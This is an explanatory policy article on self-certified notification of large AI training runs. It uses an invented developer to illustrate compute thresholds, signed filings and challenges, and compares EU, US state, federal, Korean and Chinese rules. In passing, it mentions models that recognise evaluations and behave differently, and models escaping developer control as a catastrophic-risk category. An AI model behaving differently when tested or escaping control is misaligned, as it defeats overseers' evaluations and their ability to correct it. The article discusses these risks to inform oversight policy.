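# Self-certified notification of large AI training runs and deployments

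## What a self-certified notification regime is

A self-certified notification regime requires a company to file certain facts with a public authority before it starts a large artificial intelligence training run or puts a large model into use. A named officer must sign to say that the facts are true, and the company may then go ahead without waiting for permission. A penalty for false statements should keep the company honest, as should the right of people outside the authority to claim that a statement is false.

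### One filing from start to finish

Larkfield, an invented company, plans to build a new language model. It has rented 100,000 specialised chips for the *training run*, the computation that sets the model's parameters. These are the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. The run's *training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the form computers use for decimals. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in operations per second, is then like the car's speed. If each of Larkfield's chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, together they perform about 3.5 ×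 10^24 a day, and a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP takes 87 days.

The law where Larkfield works requires anyone planning a training run above 10^26 FLOP, a limit known as a *compute threshold*, to file a notification with the authority. Six weeks before the start, Larkfield's staff fill in a form with the planned training compute, the number and location of the chips, the start date and the person responsible. The chief technology officer checks the form against the engineering plan and signs it. The authority's server returns a receipt. The run begins on the planned date, whether or not anyone at the authority has opened the file.

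After the training run ends, Larkfield's engineers spend some weeks using the model to write code. This is *internal deployment*, the use of a model inside the company that made it. *Deployment* in general means making a model available for use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that internal use and small trials with paid testers blur the line between development and deployment, and that a thief can steal a model before its release. A duty to notify that began only at public release would come too late for these cases. The law that covers Larkfield therefore requires a second filing before the first internal use.

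A year later a technician at the data centre tells the authority that the chips drew full power for 145 days. At that rate they would have performed 5 × 10^26 operations, well over the declared figure. The technician's formal claim is called a *challenge*, and the authority responds by demanding the chip logs. Larkfield may have an innocent explanation, such as having trained a second, smaller model on the same chips or changed its plan after the officer signed. A later change of plan does not make the original forecast a lie, which is why a sensible law also requires a correction when plans change. But if the officer already knew of the longer plan on the day of signing, the filing was false and the penalty applies.

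### The four parts

Larkfield's story contains everything the regime needs: a trigger, a signed filing, a penalty for falsehood and a route for challenge.

The trigger determines who must file and when. Pistillo and colleagues argue that training compute is a suitable trigger because a developer can estimate it before training and others can verify it afterwards. It is also a rough proxy for how capable a model will be. They describe it as a filter for further scrutiny, not a precise measure of harm, and note that there is no agreed standard for counting it. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from a broad mass of data, and leave out trial runs and the later rounds that refine the model. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its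 definition of a *frontier developer*, the kind of company it would regulate, includes one that has only "initiated the training" of a model above the threshold. Larkfield's run passes 10^26 FLOP on its 29th day, so a duty that applied only after a model crossed the threshold would leave the authority without notice for the first four weeks.

The officer who signs the filing should have to vouch only for *certifiable facts*, which are definite statements that the officer knows to be true when signing and that someone else can check. "We will use 100,000 chips at this address" is a certifiable fact, but "Our model is safe" is not. The results of *evaluations*, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, fall between the two. An officer can certify that the company ran a given test and got a given score, without certifying what the score means.

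The penalty applies to *false certification*, which means signing a statement that is untrue or misleading with whatever state of mind the law requires. That might be knowledge, recklessness or carelessness. Without the penalty, filing would in effect be voluntary. Because an authority cannot watch every data centre, the regime also needs a route for challenge, which lets employees, competitors, landlords or researchers report what they know to someone with the power to act on it. Without that route, Larkfield's technician would have nowhere to report what happened.

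### How it differs from its neighbours

Legislators and commentators use "registration", "notification" and "licensing" loosely, sometimes in the same sentence. Two tests sort out most of the confusion.

| Arrangement | Who vouches for the facts? | May the developer proceed without an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certified notification | A named officer of the developer | Yes, once it has filed |
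| Notification with a waiting period | A named officer of the developer | Yes, after a set number of days without objection |
| Approval (licensing) | The developer supplies them; the authority must be satisfied of them | No |
| Simple registration | The developer, with no officer personally answerable | Yes, once it has made the entry |
| Third-party audit | An outside auditor | Yes, unless another rule makes the audit a condition |
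| Incident reporting | The developer, about something that has already gone wrong | Yes; the activity is already under way |
| Voluntary commitments | The developer, under no legal duty | Yes |

A self-certified notification regime most closely resembles simple registration. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database in which developers enter their largest models before release, with no licence or mandatory safety standard. Adding a signing officer and a right of challenge would make this registry a self-certified notification regime for deployment. Requiring registration at the start of training would extend it to development.

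The term "self-certification" can also be misleading. Anderljung and colleagues use it for voluntary schemes in which companies attest that they meet safety standards, which they think will probably not be enough for the most capable models. In the regime described here, filing is compulsory, and the officer attests to something narrower than meeting safety standards.

A government power to stop a dangerous model differs from approval. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under negotiation in the US Senate that contains such a power. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (CNA) summarises a separate draft that the AI company Anthropic was circulating in October 2026. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than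 $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Developers would not need consent to begin, so the draft resembles notification on the second test. It fails the first because outside evaluators would do much of the vouching.

### The hard case: notification with a waiting period

Suppose Larkfield must file and then wait thirty days, during which the authority may object. Merger control in the United States works roughly this way. Is such a rule notification or approval?

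If the authority does nothing during a waiting period, the developer may proceed when the period ends, whereas under an approval regime it would have to keep waiting. A slow or understaffed office therefore cannot hold a company up indefinitely, which is why a waiting period still counts as notification. It becomes approval in practice, however, if the authority may restart the period whenever it asks for more information, or if it can halt the run by objecting, without having to persuade a court.

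The waiting period also costs money, and the amount depends on when the developer can file. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip per hour, Larkfield's 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day, so thirty idle days cost $144 million. If the company can file while the data centre is still under construction, the wait costs it almost nothing. A waiting period therefore works best for facts that a developer knows early, such as the planned compute and the site, and badly for anything it learns only when the chips are ready or the model exists.

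In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how governments might deliberately move from notification to approval. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs. As risks grow, regulators might require a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually their own prior approval. People who dislike licensing will see this sequence as a reason to reject notification. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, though they also list licensing among the things it could make possible. Both statements can be true. Notification does not commit governments to requiring approval, but it does create the office and records that approval would need.

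### The case for it, premise by premise

The argument for notification has four premises: developers hold the facts the authority needs, the authority has too few staff to discover or judge everything itself, filing is a small burden, and the sanctions for lying outweigh the gains.

The least disputed premise is that developers hold the facts. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly observe in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023) that policymakers know only what companies have chosen to disclose about these models. Belfield adds that, until recently, governments learned of a new leading model when its maker announced it, unless the company volunteered the news earlier. But the premise is much stronger for what goes into a model than for what the model can do. Larkfield knows how many chips it rented but may not know its model's capabilities, because, as Anderljung and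 colleagues stress, dangerous ones can arise unpredictably and escape notice. A model may even recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as *evaluation awareness*. The sections on computing power, on which facts a developer can certify, and on hard-to-verify risks cover how far the premise holds.

The shortage of staff that supports notification must be a shortage of people able to judge whether a plan is safe, because a modest office could read every filing. Belfield expects only a few companies to be capable of the largest runs, and each of them only once or twice a year. McKernon and colleagues say that licensing demands more resources from both regulators and companies than a registry does, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator with too little expertise may fall under the influence of the industry it oversees. But an authority short of experts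 will also struggle to catch false filings. Outside challengers are meant to fill this gap, and the sections on challenges and on adding audits or approval cover whether they can.

The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would mainly collect information developers already have, with a check twice a year that each entry is still accurate. Filing would take little effort for a company about to run 100,000 chips for 87 days. The larger burdens come from disclosing the information. They acknowledge that a leak could expose trade secrets or help others build dangerous systems, and that developers may avoid registering for fear of attracting further regulation. Existing laws and the record of other industries show how heavy these burdens become in practice.

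The last premise depends on arithmetic. A company that cares only about money will file honestly if *p* × *F* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the chance that someone exposes the lie, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from lying. If lying saves Larkfield $10 million and the chance of exposure is one in twenty, any fine below $200 million leaves the lie profitable on average. Penalties raise *F* and challenges raise *p*, so if one is weak, the other must be stronger. Neither helps when the signer honestly does not know the truth, because most false-statement laws punish only those with a guilty state of mind. The sections on penalties, challenges and other industries give what evidence there is about the real sizes of *p* and *F*.

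Hadfield and colleagues offer a further argument that does not depend on catching liars. They say most companies that comply will mean no harm, so a simple duty to register helps reveal the few that evade it and deserve a closer look. This works only if the authority has some other way to learn of unregistered runs, because companies that evade registration and companies that have trained nothing are both missing from the list.

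### Where the idea came from, 2023 to 2025

The early proposals mixed notification with licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to a US Senate subcommittee "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold. The same month Microsoft published a plan for "licensing requirements such as advance notification of large training runs", which treats notification as a kind of licensing requirement, though the two are different. Pistillo and colleagues record both proposals, along with Microsoft's support for a national registry of high-risk systems that the public could inspect.

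That July, Hadfield and colleagues proposed a registry that would collect each large model's size, training methods, data and known capabilities, and left the decision on licensing for later. Deceptive disclosure would bring substantial penalties, at the least removal from the register, and using an unregistered model would be unlawful. Together, these rules would let the authority take a model off the market by removing it from the register. The disclosures would be confidential, which protects trade secrets but prevents outsiders from contesting the figures. A year later, McKernon and colleagues kept the duty on business customers to check registration, which would confirm that a filing exists but not that it is true, and proposed fines set as a share of the developer's annual turnover.

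President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which Pistillo and colleagues call the first living example of such a threshold, and required companies to report on planned as well as current training. In April 2024 four US senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed a framework that combined notice of development with evaluation and a licence before deployment. The Commerce Department published a draft reporting rule under the executive order in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which left the draft rule in doubt.

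The states then largely took the lead. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws that the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) describes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CNA reported the same month that Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law.

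## The laws and bills that come closest

None of the AI laws and bills compared here requires everything that Larkfield had to do. The European Union's AI Act comes closest on timing, because it can require a company to report a model before training begins. New York's law comes closest on registration. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop or run a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. But that statement describes the company, not its training runs, and neither law requires an officer's signature. Most of the other American duties apply at release or later.

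| Law or bill | Who must file | When | What they file, and with whom | Must an officer sign? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Providers of general-purpose models that meet the 10^25 FLOP condition | Within two weeks of meeting the condition or of knowing that the model will meet it | Information showing that the model meets it, to the European Commission | No | In force |
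| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | At deployment; every three months for internal use | A public report on the model; risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act: disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state; renewed every two years | Names, addresses, owners and contacts, to the Department of Financial Services | No | Portal open; duty begins 1 January 2027 |
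| New York, RAISE Act: reports | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | At deployment; every three months for internal use | A public report on the model; risk summaries to the Department of Financial Services | No | Begins 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Similar to California | Similar to California, with independent audits added | None reported | Begins at the start of 2027 |
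| H.R. 9925, July 2026 text | Large frontier developers for the statement; all frontier developers for the model report | Statement before developing, deploying or operating, after a grace period; report at deployment | A statement like New York's and quarterly risk summaries, to the Commerce Department; a public report on the model | No | Not passed; under revision |

### Notice before training

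The European duty falls on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, the company that puts it on the market. Article 51 of the AI Act treats a model as posing *systemic risk* if it matches the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes it does once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met".

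Those last words determine whether notice comes before training. Larkfield's run would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP on its third day, so if the two weeks always began at that point, the company could file as late as day 17. But Larkfield's managers know when they approve the plan that the run will be thirty times the threshold. If they approve it four months before training starts, notice is due about three and a half months before the start. A company that plans a run just below the threshold and extends it at the last moment would know only then, and could lawfully notify after training had started. Article 52 contains no test for when a company "knows", so a cautious lawyer might count from the approval of the budget, while others might wait until the engineers confirm that the run is working.

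The notice can be short, because it needs only the information that shows the model meets the condition. For a model that meets the compute threshold, that is one number and the evidence for it. This is about as close as any of these laws comes to requiring only a fact that the provider can certify. The article does not require the provider to say where the run takes place or to submit a plan for making the model safe.

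The provider may, however, attach an argument that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. This part of the procedure depends on judgement rather than fact. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model keeps the systemic-risk label. Article 52 contains no waiting period, so the provider does not have to stop training while the Commission considers the argument.

If a provider does not notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model, the Commission may still designate it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. A company that wants the Commission to reconsider such a designation must wait at least six months and bring new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, so a competitor or researcher can notice when a model on the market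 is missing from it. Outsiders cannot easily do this for a model still in training, when early notice would be most useful.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 briefly imposed a wider duty on companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful models. They had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it from theft and sabotage, who held the model's parameters, and how the model had performed in adversarial safety tests. The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. Larkfield and its landlord might therefore both have reported on the same 100,000 chips, and an official could have compared the two reports.

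In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed a rule to make this reporting routine. Every three months, a company would have reported any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the following six months. A run planned well in advance would therefore have first appeared in a filing three to six months before it began. The bureau could then have sent questions, and the company would have had thirty days to answer. Of the measures discussed here, this draft had the clearest duty to give notice before training, because it set fixed filing dates instead of relying, as the European rule does, on when a company knows it will cross the threshold.

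The department never finalized its draft rule after President Trump revoked the order, so the rule never took effect. In June 2026, the White House issued a new executive order that asks for early access to AI models for oversight, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Early access lets officials examine a model that already exists, but it does not notify them of upcoming training runs.

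### Registering the company

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, will administer it. *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a report on the governor's plans by the local radio station WRFA, described the Act's newly appointed deputy director as DIGIT's first full-time hire, with more to follow. The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported, and large developers have until 1 January to register.

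Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of state law, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement must list the company's names, main address, New York offices, owners and three contacts. A privately held company must name everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more, or held one in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company need name only holders of 50 percent or more. Although the duty applies to developing a model, the statement does not have to disclose a planned training run or its compute, site or start date.

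Suppose Larkfield registers in January 2027 and begins its 3 × 10^26 FLOP run in June. It files nothing new in June, because its names, addresses, owners and contacts are the same as before. DIGIT would know whom to contact at the company, but not that the run had begun. The statement lasts two years unless the model changes hands or the reported information changes materially, and Larkfield could train several models in that time.

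DIGIT may be able to close this gap without a new law. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which on a plain reading lets the office add questions to the form. If it added one about planned training runs, a new run would probably count as a material change to the reported information, and Larkfield would have to update its statement. A developer could object that the legislature's own list, which includes addresses and shareholders, shows that legislators intended narrower disclosure. But the wording is broad, and using it to require notice of training would be easier for New York than passing another bill.

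Coverage is a separate weakness. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used or "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations of computing power. Including intention is useful because the Act then covers Larkfield from the first day of its run, four weeks before the run passes that threshold. However, only a *large* frontier developer has to register, meaning one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with several billion dollars from investors and few customers could carry out the world's largest training run without filing a statement.

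The Act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company that trains a model in Texas and has not yet offered it to New Yorkers may have no obligations under the Act for that model during training. The biggest companies will already have registered because of their earlier models, so this limit matters mainly for newcomers. Accredited colleges and universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research, as is Empire AI, a research consortium.

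H.R. 9925, the federal FRONTIER Act, contains a rule similar to New York's. Under the July 2026 House text, a large frontier developer would need a current disclosure statement on file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The required contents are almost the same as New York's, but the company would renew the statement every year instead of every two. The Under Secretary would decide the statement's form, but the bill lacks New York's open-ended phrase about information the office requires, so officials would find it harder than in New York to add a question about planned training.

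The federal money test is better suited to the industry. It covers a frontier developer whose group, over the preceding 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Larkfield's well-funded rival with few customers would probably have to register under this test, though a company with no sales would still be exempt. The Under Secretary could raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If better training methods made smaller runs dangerous, only Congress could extend the duty to them.

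A grace period would delay notice from newcomers. The requirement to have a statement on file would begin a year after the bill became law or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large frontier developer, whichever came later. A company cannot qualify until it has started a qualifying run. Larkfield's run lasts 87 days, so if it were the company's first, Larkfield could finish it before the law required it to have a statement on file with the government.

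### Reports at release and afterwards

Documents that describe specific models are mostly due when the model is deployed. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, set the pattern by requiring a frontier developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. New York adopted the same approach and, as Mondaq notes, the same compute and revenue thresholds.

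In New York, the basic report gives the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of *catastrophic risk* and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than a billion dollars of damage. Only certain causes count, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model's escape from its developer's control. The developer may put all the required information in a *system card*, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model, so a company that already publishes thorough system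 cards will have little extra to write.

The California and New York laws and H.R. 9925 all use training compute to determine which companies they cover, but none of them requires the developer to report it. The authority receives a list of supported languages but no figure that it could compare with a chip lease or an electricity bill. In Europe, the notice mainly has to demonstrate the compute figure. The European approach is better for a regime meant to rest on checkable facts. A company that wrongly decides its model is below the American threshold files nothing, and the authority has no declared number with which to start an inquiry.

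"Deployment" also has a narrower meaning in these laws than in ordinary speech. Under the New York Act, it means making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Larkfield could let outside testers use its new model for weeks without publishing a report. Its engineers' use of the model to write code would not count as deployment either.

A large frontier developer in New York must send DIGIT a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. California has a similar duty, and so does the July text of H.R. 9925. New York's Department of Financial Services may agree to another reasonable schedule, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The National Law Review reports that the department's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter. If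 Larkfield began to use a model internally on 2 January 2027, its summary for that quarter would be due on 30 April, almost four months later. The law in Larkfield's story required a filing before the first internal use. The quarterly summary is useful, but it covers a risk the company is already running, so it does not give officials advance notice.

These filings also don't cover the period before internal use begins. A developer could spend months training a model, decide not to use or release it, and never have to report on it. If the training itself carries a risk, for example because a thief might copy the half-finished model, the authority would learn of it only after an incident that the company had to report. The deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to The Paypers, a trade publication on payments.

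It briefly describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as imposing requirements similar to California's, plus independent audits of safety compliance, from the start of 2027. Infobae gives the same outline. Neither account mentions a notice before training, and the American Enterprise Institute's summary of the three state laws also suggests that SB 315 doesn't require one. Unless these accounts missed something in the text of SB 315, the law strengthens checks on what companies have published but doesn't provide earlier warning of what they plan.

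### Where H.R. 9925 stands

The text of 22 July 2026 may change before Congress votes on it. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft was split up because a single bill of that size would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Obernolte introduced the part on frontier models on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

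The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, as Saxena reported, Obernolte said at a broadband industry conference that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the parts of the package might be ready for a floor vote in December. None of those parts had reached the House floor by then.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that, by the start of December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, its other main author, who had not signed on to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI systems to develop their own successors with people doing little of the work.

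The largest change is that Trahan's revision would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. According to her office, the bill as introduced would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Under the revision, New York's registration rule might remain in force, in which case a large developer would file both a state registration and a federal statement.

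The new disclosure duty could bring the bill closer to a notification regime, because self-improvement happens inside a company before any release. If companies had to disclose such work before starting it, the authority would get advance notice, but a quarterly account would resemble the summaries already in the July text. Politico's description, as Lau and colleagues relay it, does not make clear when companies would have to disclose.

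The timing favours introducing a new version of the bill in the next Congress. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Trahan will have more influence over the next version than she had over this one.

### South Korea and China

Under Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, a company whose system exceeds a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The company does not have to announce a training run in advance.

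China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a service that can shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice officials examine these services before launch, so the procedure is closer to approval than to notification. Because the duty applies only to public services, a Chinese laboratory that trained a very large model purely for its own research would not be covered.

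### Signatures, penalties and challenges

Of the four parts, the trigger is the best developed in these laws and the signature is the least developed. Article 52 does not mention a signing officer. New York's Act requires three contacts to receive inquiries, but they do not have to vouch for anything. By contrast, SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance.

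H.R. 9925 requires signatures from outside reviewers. The lead auditor must certify the results of a yearly audit, and for the very largest developers, the lead partner of a licensed verification organisation must certify that its report is accurate and omits nothing material. An outsider would answer personally for a report about Larkfield, but nobody at the company would do so for its own statement.

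Both the New York Act and the federal bill penalize the company for false information. New York lets members of the public report suspected safety incidents to DIGIT, but the Act has no similar procedure for reporting a false disclosure statement. Larkfield's technician knows that the chips drew full power for 58 days longer than planned. That is not a safety incident under the Act, and because the company never had to declare its training compute, its statement contains no figure that the technician could contradict.

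## Computing power: when to file and how a declared figure is checked

Larkfield's technician could challenge the company's filing only because the filing included a figure for training compute. Any such figure is an estimate that engineers calculate from other quantities, and they have two common methods for doing so. The simplest check an authority can make is to compare the results of the two methods.

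### Two estimates of one run

The hardware method starts from the chips. Training compute *C* is the number of chips *N*, times the peak speed of each chip *H*, times the *utilisation* *U* (the average share of that peak speed the chips achieve), times the running time in seconds *L*:

*C* = *N* × *H* × *U* × *L*

Suppose Larkfield later plans a smaller run, using 50,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the figure for Nvidia's H100 in the worked examples of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). At 40 percent utilisation, the run takes 50,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds, or about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

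Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips to finish a step. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 percent. Larkfield's run would take 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP at 20 percent and 2.3 × 10^26 at 60 percent. A 90-day run on the same chips could therefore fall on either side of the American threshold of 10^26. Peak speed also depends on the number format. A chip performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a filing that omits the format leaves room for a twofold error.

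The parameter method starts from the model. Developers split their training text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. For each token the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more. With *P* parameters and *D* training tokens, the total is:

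*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

If Larkfield's model has 5 × 10^11 parameters and trains on 4 × 10^13 tokens, the answer is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

This formula suits a standard "dense" model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. If Larkfield's model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the estimate would fall to 1.2 × 10^25. Very long training texts add some work that the formula leaves out, though usually not much. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues found that the formula differed from a detailed calculation by about 6 percent.

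Larkfield's two estimates, 1.5 and 1.2 × 10^26, differ by more than that, but a gap of this size is ordinary. Across 23 models for which developers had published enough detail, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a wide spread, and earlier work found differences of up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates and would compare their geometric mean, about 1.35 × 10^26 here, with the threshold. (An annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean, which is almost the same here.) The European Commission is less strict and accepts any method, provided that in the company's best judgement the figure is accurate to within 30 percent, so Larkfield could honestly report either estimate.

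If an authority wanted only one estimate, the hardware method would be the better choice. A landlord or electricity supplier can confirm some of its inputs, and it reveals less about how the company builds its models than parameter counts and dataset sizes do. But it counts everything the chips did, so if the law excludes certain kinds of computation from the total, the authority needs the parameter method to separate them.

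### When a developer knows

A developer becomes more certain of a training run's size as its start approaches. Erben and colleagues divide this process into six "knowledge points" and consider each as a possible filing date.

| Knowledge point | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of filing then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Rough design and the most compute it could use | Very high uncertainty |
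| 2. Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Design, approximate parameter count, amount of data | Compute estimate still rough |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested design and training settings | Plans may still change |
| 4. Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed chips | Little time for officials to prepare |
| 5. Start of training | First day | Actual speed and consumption | Late for prevention |
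| 6. End of training | Typically 2 to 6 months after the start | Final total | Too late for prevention |

While Larkfield is still negotiating for a data centre, it knows the largest run the building could support but may never carry it out. Scaling experiments, which are small training runs that engineers use to predict how the full model will behave, remove much of the doubt. They also replace the guessed utilisation of 20 to 60 percent with a measured figure. Soon afterwards the company fixes the configuration and commits the chips.

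Erben and colleagues recommend filing at this fourth point, when the estimate is reliable and most of the money is still unspent. This timing also helps a regime that depends on penalties, because a commitment of 50,000 chips produces dated contracts and budget approvals that an investigator can later use to establish what the company knew and when. The study's estimates of how much notice this would give are inconsistent. Its summary puts the final decisions on compute three to four weeks before training, while its detailed timetable puts them a few days to two weeks before. Since companies differ, a law would do better to name the event that triggers the filing than to rely on a typical number of days.

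Short notice leaves little time to ask about security before a training run begins. It matters less to officials who want to examine the finished model, because training takes months and they would still have most of that time to prepare. Erben and colleagues suggest a fuller filing when training ends and another when the model is final.

In Europe the filing date depends on what "known" means in Article 52 of the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines take it to mean the point when a provider can reasonably foresee that its model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold. Companies allocate compute before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run starts and, if the estimate meets the threshold, to notify the Commission within two weeks. A company whose estimate falls short must keep tracking its actual and expected compute use. The guidelines do not bind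 providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will enforce the Act on this basis. A provider that waits until its engineers confirm that the run is working therefore risks filing late.

A notice could still arrive after a run has passed the threshold. If Larkfield made its estimate the day before training and took the full two weeks to file, the notice would arrive on about the 13th day, when the run had already used 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the European threshold. The Commission could argue that Larkfield had not filed "without delay". A rule requiring developers to file when they commit to a run, and in any case before the first day of training, would avoid that argument.

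The Commission asks only for the estimate, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider reached it. Erben and colleagues would add the type and number of chips for each phase of training, the expected utilisation and number format, the assumptions behind the estimate, the shortest and longest planned duration, and a timetable. These additions would give an inspector something to check, and the signing officer would not have to predict one exact total. If Larkfield measured utilisation of 35 to 45 percent in trial runs and planned to train for 80 to 100 days, the total would lie between 1.2 and 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The officer could certify those inputs and that even the lowest forecast exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

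### Runs without a clear beginning

Filing at commitment works best when a company makes one decision to start one run. Some developers instead keep updating the same model, so compute accumulates with no obvious start or end. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a company should file when it commits to a training programme it expects to exceed the threshold within a defined period.

The length of the forecast period can change the filing date by months. Suppose a model has already used 6 × 10^25 FLOP and its developer adds 2 × 10^23 a day. It will cross 10^26 after 200 days. If the law requires a one-year forecast, the developer must file now. If the forecast only has to cover the company's current budget period, and the company budgets by the quarter, the filing is not due until day 180. The law should therefore set the forecast period itself.

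Large *post-training* runs, which refine a model after pre-training, raise a similar problem. Such runs used to take little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one common kind, training on example answers, took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training for Llama 3.1 405B. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for step-by-step reasoning, they put post-training at about 20 percent of the compute budget. A developer can also start such work quickly, because the model already exists. The Commission treats everything the same provider does after the start of the large pre-training run as part of one model, so the model's compute total keeps growing and the provider must keep checking it.

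To reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers leave smaller operations out of detailed tracking if together they use less than 20 percent of the total compute. This is sensible for a run far above the threshold but risky for one near it. A model with 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and 0.15 × 10^26 of post-training is over the American threshold, but the post-training is only 14 percent of the total. The developer might never count the post-training that took the model over the threshold unless the authority asked for it.

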